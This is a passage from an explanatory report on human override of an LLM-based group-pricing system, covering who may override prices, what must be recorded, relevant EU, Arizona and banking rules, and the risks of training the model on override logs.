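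A correction that must hold should therefore go to software as well as to the LLM. If the operator rules out the agency contract, software can remove it from the LLM's options and reject any answer that uses it. If the operator enters 42 passengers, the calculation can take 42 directly from the form. An instruction such as "prefer a bundle if the group seems likely to want one" is too vague for software to enforce, so the company has to test whether its LLM follows it.

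## Who may override, and what must be recorded?

A company should decide who may amend the tariff separately from who may correct a group size, because a tariff change affects every later booking and a group-size correction affects only one. Research offers little guidance on this. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLMs and found that the literature calls for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule.

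The boat company could divide the authority like this.

| Change | Who may make it | When a second person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Any operator | If the price falls by more than a set limit |
| Choose another path | Any operator | Same limit |
| Switch the rule set | Any operator if the policies settle which one applies, otherwise a manager | Same limit |
| Amend a rule | The manager responsible for the tariff | Always, after software has tested the change on past bookings |
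| Lift a block | A manager who has not worked on the booking | The manager is the second person |

The approval limit applies to the change in price because a small correction to a fact can affect the price more than a switch to a different rule set. Suppose the limit is 300 yuan. Switching 42 passengers to the agency contract lowers the price by 210 yuan and needs no approval, but changing the number of passengers from 39 to 40 lowers it by 330 yuan and needs approval. Software should add up all the changes to a booking so that nobody can avoid approval by making several small ones.

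A second person can check the first person's decision, or both can decide separately without seeing each other's answer. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes both methods. Deciding separately prevents one person from influencing the other but doubles the work. It would suit a new tariff, where two employees could each copy the prices from the policy document and software could compare the two copies. This would catch most copying errors, such as 66 yuan instead of 60, and the company would do it only once per policy rather than for every booking.

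Handling single cases and changing the rules should be separate jobs. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that writes medication instructions for patients, in which reviewers correct individual texts, supervisors watch for trends, and rule owners change the rules, prompts and thresholds. The team has built the system but has not yet tested it with users.

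### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The high-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits, but not pricing boat trips for groups.

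These duties do not apply yet. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that they took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

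A system that lets operators refuse any output but not force an invalid one through would probably comply with the Act, but one whose operators can only confirm or stop might not, since the Act mentions overriding as well as disregarding. Jerry and colleagues complain that the Act gives limited guidance on building effective oversight into a system.

It is similarly unclear under European data protection law when a person's involvement in an automated decision counts as meaningful. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft tool from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), quotes the view that the few existing court decisions don't make this easier to define.

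### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), a narrower rule that took effect after 30 June 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review every denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The rule covers claims and requests for approval before treatment. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

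The statute doesn't mention AI. An earlier version, which the Arizona House of Representatives summarised, would have banned insurers from using AI to deny care on medical grounds. The final wording covers more sources of recommendations, so a director can't rely solely on a nurse's either, but it lets an insurer use AI to prepare every denial.

The rule applies only to denials, where a mistake can leave a patient without treatment. It sets no minimum time for a review. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do 96 in an eight-hour day, so an insurer whose software proposes 1,000 denials a day would need more than ten reviewers. If that insurer had only one medical director, it could comply formally but could not review every denial properly.

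Records should show the data and rules behind a decision as well as who was responsible for it. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, a commercial summary, Arizona stopped requiring the medical director's signature on certain denial letters in September 2025, but insurers must still keep internal records of who was responsible. Knight argues in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most insurers can prove that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can show the data and rules as they stood at the time. The article comes from a vendor and gives no figures for this claim, but insurers do need such records, because one that changed a rule in June can't explain a March denial with the June version.

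### What banks already have to do

Banks have had detailed rules on overrides for much longer. Many use their own models to rate borrowers by their risk of default, and the ratings affect how much capital the bank must hold. SAMA's *Overrides* (2006), a Saudi central bank rule that no longer applies, required banks to name the staff who could approve overrides and to track separately how the overridden ratings performed.

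The main European text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). Its Article 172(3), as it stood in UK law in January 2024, requires a bank to do the following:

- document when people may override the inputs or outputs of a rating, and who approves this;
- record each override and the people responsible;
- analyse how the overridden cases perform later, including a separate analysis for each person responsible.

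For loans to companies, banks and governments, Article 173 of the same Regulation also requires someone who doesn't directly benefit from the lending decision to complete or approve the rating. Similarly, a sales manager at the boat company whose bonus depends on a booking would be a poor choice to approve its discount.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) separate overrides of inputs from overrides of outputs, much as a pricing system separates a corrected group size from a different path. According to the copy in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should limit how far an override can make a borrower look safer but not how far it can make one look riskier. This works because regulators mainly want banks to hold enough capital. Pricing has no such safe direction, since a price that is too low costs the company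 money and one that is too high costs the customer. The 300-yuan limit protects only the company, so the company should also recheck a sample of the overrides that raise a price.

When experts adjust the rating model itself, the EBA's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* also requires the bank to justify the adjustment, analyse its effect on the model's performance, and document the assumptions and the experts involved. The boat company could ask for the same when a manager rewrites a condition in the tariff.

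Later results can show whether people overrode the model in the right direction and by the right amount. In a question to the EBA, one bank described a case where the actual default rate falls between the model's estimate and the analysts'. For example, if the model predicts that 5% of a group will default, analysts change this to 2%, and 3% default, the analysts were right to lower the estimate but lowered it too far. But a bank can't see whether a borrower it turned down would have defaulted, so this check works only for loans it made.

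### Why operators may not use the right

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to override it. But the EDPS paper reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

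Targets can have the same effect as a ban. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), staff were supposed to check automated debt notices before sending them to welfare recipients. Managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees passed notices on without a proper review.

The boat company could make this mistake with an ordinary productivity target. At 30 orders an hour, an operator has two minutes for each. A five-minute call to an agent about a missing document takes as long as two and a half orders, so operators who want to meet the target will stop calling. The target could exclude orders that need a correction or a call.

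The EDPS paper notes that some operators also hold back from overriding because they fear the system will later prove right. An operator who changes a correct price to a wrong one has clearly made a personal mistake, while one who confirms a wrong price can blame the system. The European rule for banks could strengthen this incentive not to override, because it requires an analysis of each person's overrides, which an analyst can avoid by never overriding. It would be fairer to recheck a sample of both the prices each operator changed and those they confirmed, and to count both missed errors and harmful changes.

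Even people with time and authority may choose not to correct some errors. The EDPS paper describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals, set in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests above fairness. A boat company operator who notices that a customer will pay 420 yuan too much might likewise say nothing. Managers need to tell operators that overcharges are errors, and keep a tally of them.

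### The override record

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data to the decision, its effect and the feedback. For an override, one record could hold the whole chain. The example below is for the booking in which the LLM read 42 passengers as 24.

| Field | Example | Use |
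|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Booking 1187, 14 May, 10:42 | Finds the case if the agent disputes it |
| Original output | 24 passengers, branch for 20 to 39, 1,680 yuan | Shows what the system got wrong |
| Inputs | The agent's message, as the operator saw it | Shows whether the right answer was available |
| Versions | Tariff 7, prompt 12, the LLM's name and release | Allows the company to reconstruct the decision |
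| Checks | Five passed, one had nothing to test | Reveals errors that no check covers |
| Layer and change | Input override, group size from 24 to 42 | Locates the fault |
| New result | Branch for 40 or more, 2,520 yuan | Shows what the system recalculated |
| People | Changed by Li, approval not required | Identifies whom to ask |
| Reason and evidence | "Misread number", with "42 people" marked in the message | Separates errors from exceptions |
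| Later outcome | 42 passengers boarded, no complaint | Shows whether the override was right |

The company must keep the original output rather than overwrite it. The guidelines for banks also call for recording each override's date, its reason, and who made and approved it, and they recommend a preset list of reasons.

The LLM's name may not be enough to identify it, because a model can change while keeping the same name, as one did in tests by Simpson and colleagues. The company could run the same 50 test bookings every week and store the results, so it can later tell when the model changed.

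The later outcome is often the hardest field to fill in. The boat company can check group size by counting tickets at the pier. A couple of people may have stayed at home, but if a group booked as 24 arrives as 42, the booking was clearly wrong. The company has no similar count to show whether the agency contract applied.

Confirmed bookings need the same record, because a log of overrides alone omits the errors operators missed. Ticket counts for all bookings would reveal some of those errors.

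### What override rates show about faults

When operators start overriding one layer more often, the company knows where to look first. Jerry and colleagues treat repeated overrides of the same requirement as a sign that the system's performance is drifting. At the boat company, some override patterns could indicate fairly specific causes.

| What rises | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Group-size corrections for one agency | That agency's order form |
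| Group-size corrections for all agencies | The OCR software, or a change in the LLM |
| Path overrides away from one branch | The wording of that branch's condition |
| Switches away from the agency contract | The contract's description and dates |
| Lifted blocks from one check | The limit used in that check |

An override can also be logged at the wrong layer. If the LLM misreads a group size and the operator corrects the price by choosing another path, the log will show a problem with the path choice instead of the misreading. Somebody should read a few of the logged cases before changing anything.

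The override rate can rise even if the system hasn't got worse. Suppose operators override 2% of ordinary bookings and 10% of school bookings. If school bookings grow from 10% to 50% of the total in June, the overall rate rises from 2.8% to 6%, although neither type has become harder. The company should compare rates within each type of booking.

A low override rate is also hard to interpret. The EDPS paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the 3% override rate that the three invented teams shared, this figure can't show how many errors people caught.

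Banks should set a maximum acceptable rate of overrides, according to the copy of the guidelines in the Open Risk Manual. Exceeding that rate is a sensible trigger for investigating the model. If managers instead treat the rate as a limit on staff, they can meet it by discouraging overrides, as some did in Poland.

Banks also review their models every year. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017), they should specify what triggers an earlier review, such as a major change in credit policy or IT systems. For an LLM-driven system, a new model or a new tariff should trigger a review.

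### Training the LLM on overrides

A log of overrides pairs the LLM's answer with the one a person preferred, so it can be used as training data. The tourism enterprise trains its LLM on such logs, but any error that operators missed is marked as correct in them.

The table below shows how large this problem could become if, as in the earlier cost example, the system gets 150 of 1,000 prices wrong and operators change 2% of the correct ones.

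| | Operators catch 65% of errors | Operators catch 35% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Errors confirmed as correct | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Correct prices changed to wrong ones | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong answers in the log | 69.5 | 114.5 |
| System's accuracy, judged by the log | 89% | 93% |
| System's real accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The system seems to improve when operators pay less attention. A manager who relied on the log might then give operators less time per order, which would make the system look even better.

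Training only on the overrides doesn't solve the problem. In the 65% column, 17 of the 114.5 overrides are wrong, or 15%, compared with 6% of the confirmed prices. The confirmed errors may still do more damage, because they repeat the LLM's mistakes. If the LLM tends to read the date as the group size, training on the cases the operator misses reinforces that error.

Some correct overrides also make bad training examples. Suppose an operator sees the military IDs of ten veterans and lowers the price, but the log contains only the agent's message. An LLM trained on this case learns to give the discount to anyone who claims to be a veteran. The company should leave such cases out of the training data unless the log includes the documents the operator saw.

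Discarding all the overrides would also be a mistake. The bank that wrote to the EBA wanted to leave out past overrides when it first fitted a new rating model to past defaults. It argued that analysts had overridden the old model for reasons the new one might already take into account. The EBA replied that leaving out the overrides could bias the estimates. Corrected inputs still count if the new model uses them. Overridden ratings also count, but if the old ratings no longer fit the new model, the bank must adjust its estimates and add a margin for the uncertainty.

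The same distinction applies to prices. If an operator corrects a group size to 42, the correction is still right under next year's tariff, but an override that selects the "40 or more" path is useless as a training example if next year's cheapest branch starts at 30 people.

The most useful safeguard is to record how somebody verified each answer, and to train only on answers with independent support, such as a ticket count or a second employee's price. The company should also set aside a random sample of bookings for testing, have someone price them without seeing the system's answer, and never train on them. It would deploy a new version of the LLM only if that version did better on this sample. These steps follow from the arithmetic above, but verified answers take more work, so there will be fewer of them.

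Many corrections don't require training the model. Jerry and colleagues use logged feedback to change rules, prompts and thresholds, and keep a record of each version. A manager can read a reworded condition, test it on old bookings and withdraw it if it fails. It is much harder to find out what an LLM has learned from training on 4,000 logged orders.

### Who is responsible for a missed error?

If an operator confirms 1,680 yuan for 42 passengers, the record will show the operator's name next to a wrong price. The EDPS paper, which is not official EDPS policy, warns organisations against using such operators as scapegoats. It borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who protects the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

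The paper recommends investigating the causes instead. If someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. The boat company should check whether the screen showed the agent's message next to the number 24, how much time the operator had, and how often colleagues catch the same error. If operators on average miss 35% of misread group sizes, replacing the operator whose mistake reached a customer will change little.

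Operators still have some responsibility. An operator who enters a false group size to give a friend a discount has committed fraud, however well the screen works. Carelessness is harder to judge. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was paying attention.

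The organisation has responsibilities that it can't pass to an operator. According to the EDPS paper, human oversight does not justify using a defective system. Suppose the boat company's measurements show that its operators miss a third of misread group sizes, but it still sends quotes on their confirmation alone. It has accepted those errors, and it should refund the customers who paid too much.
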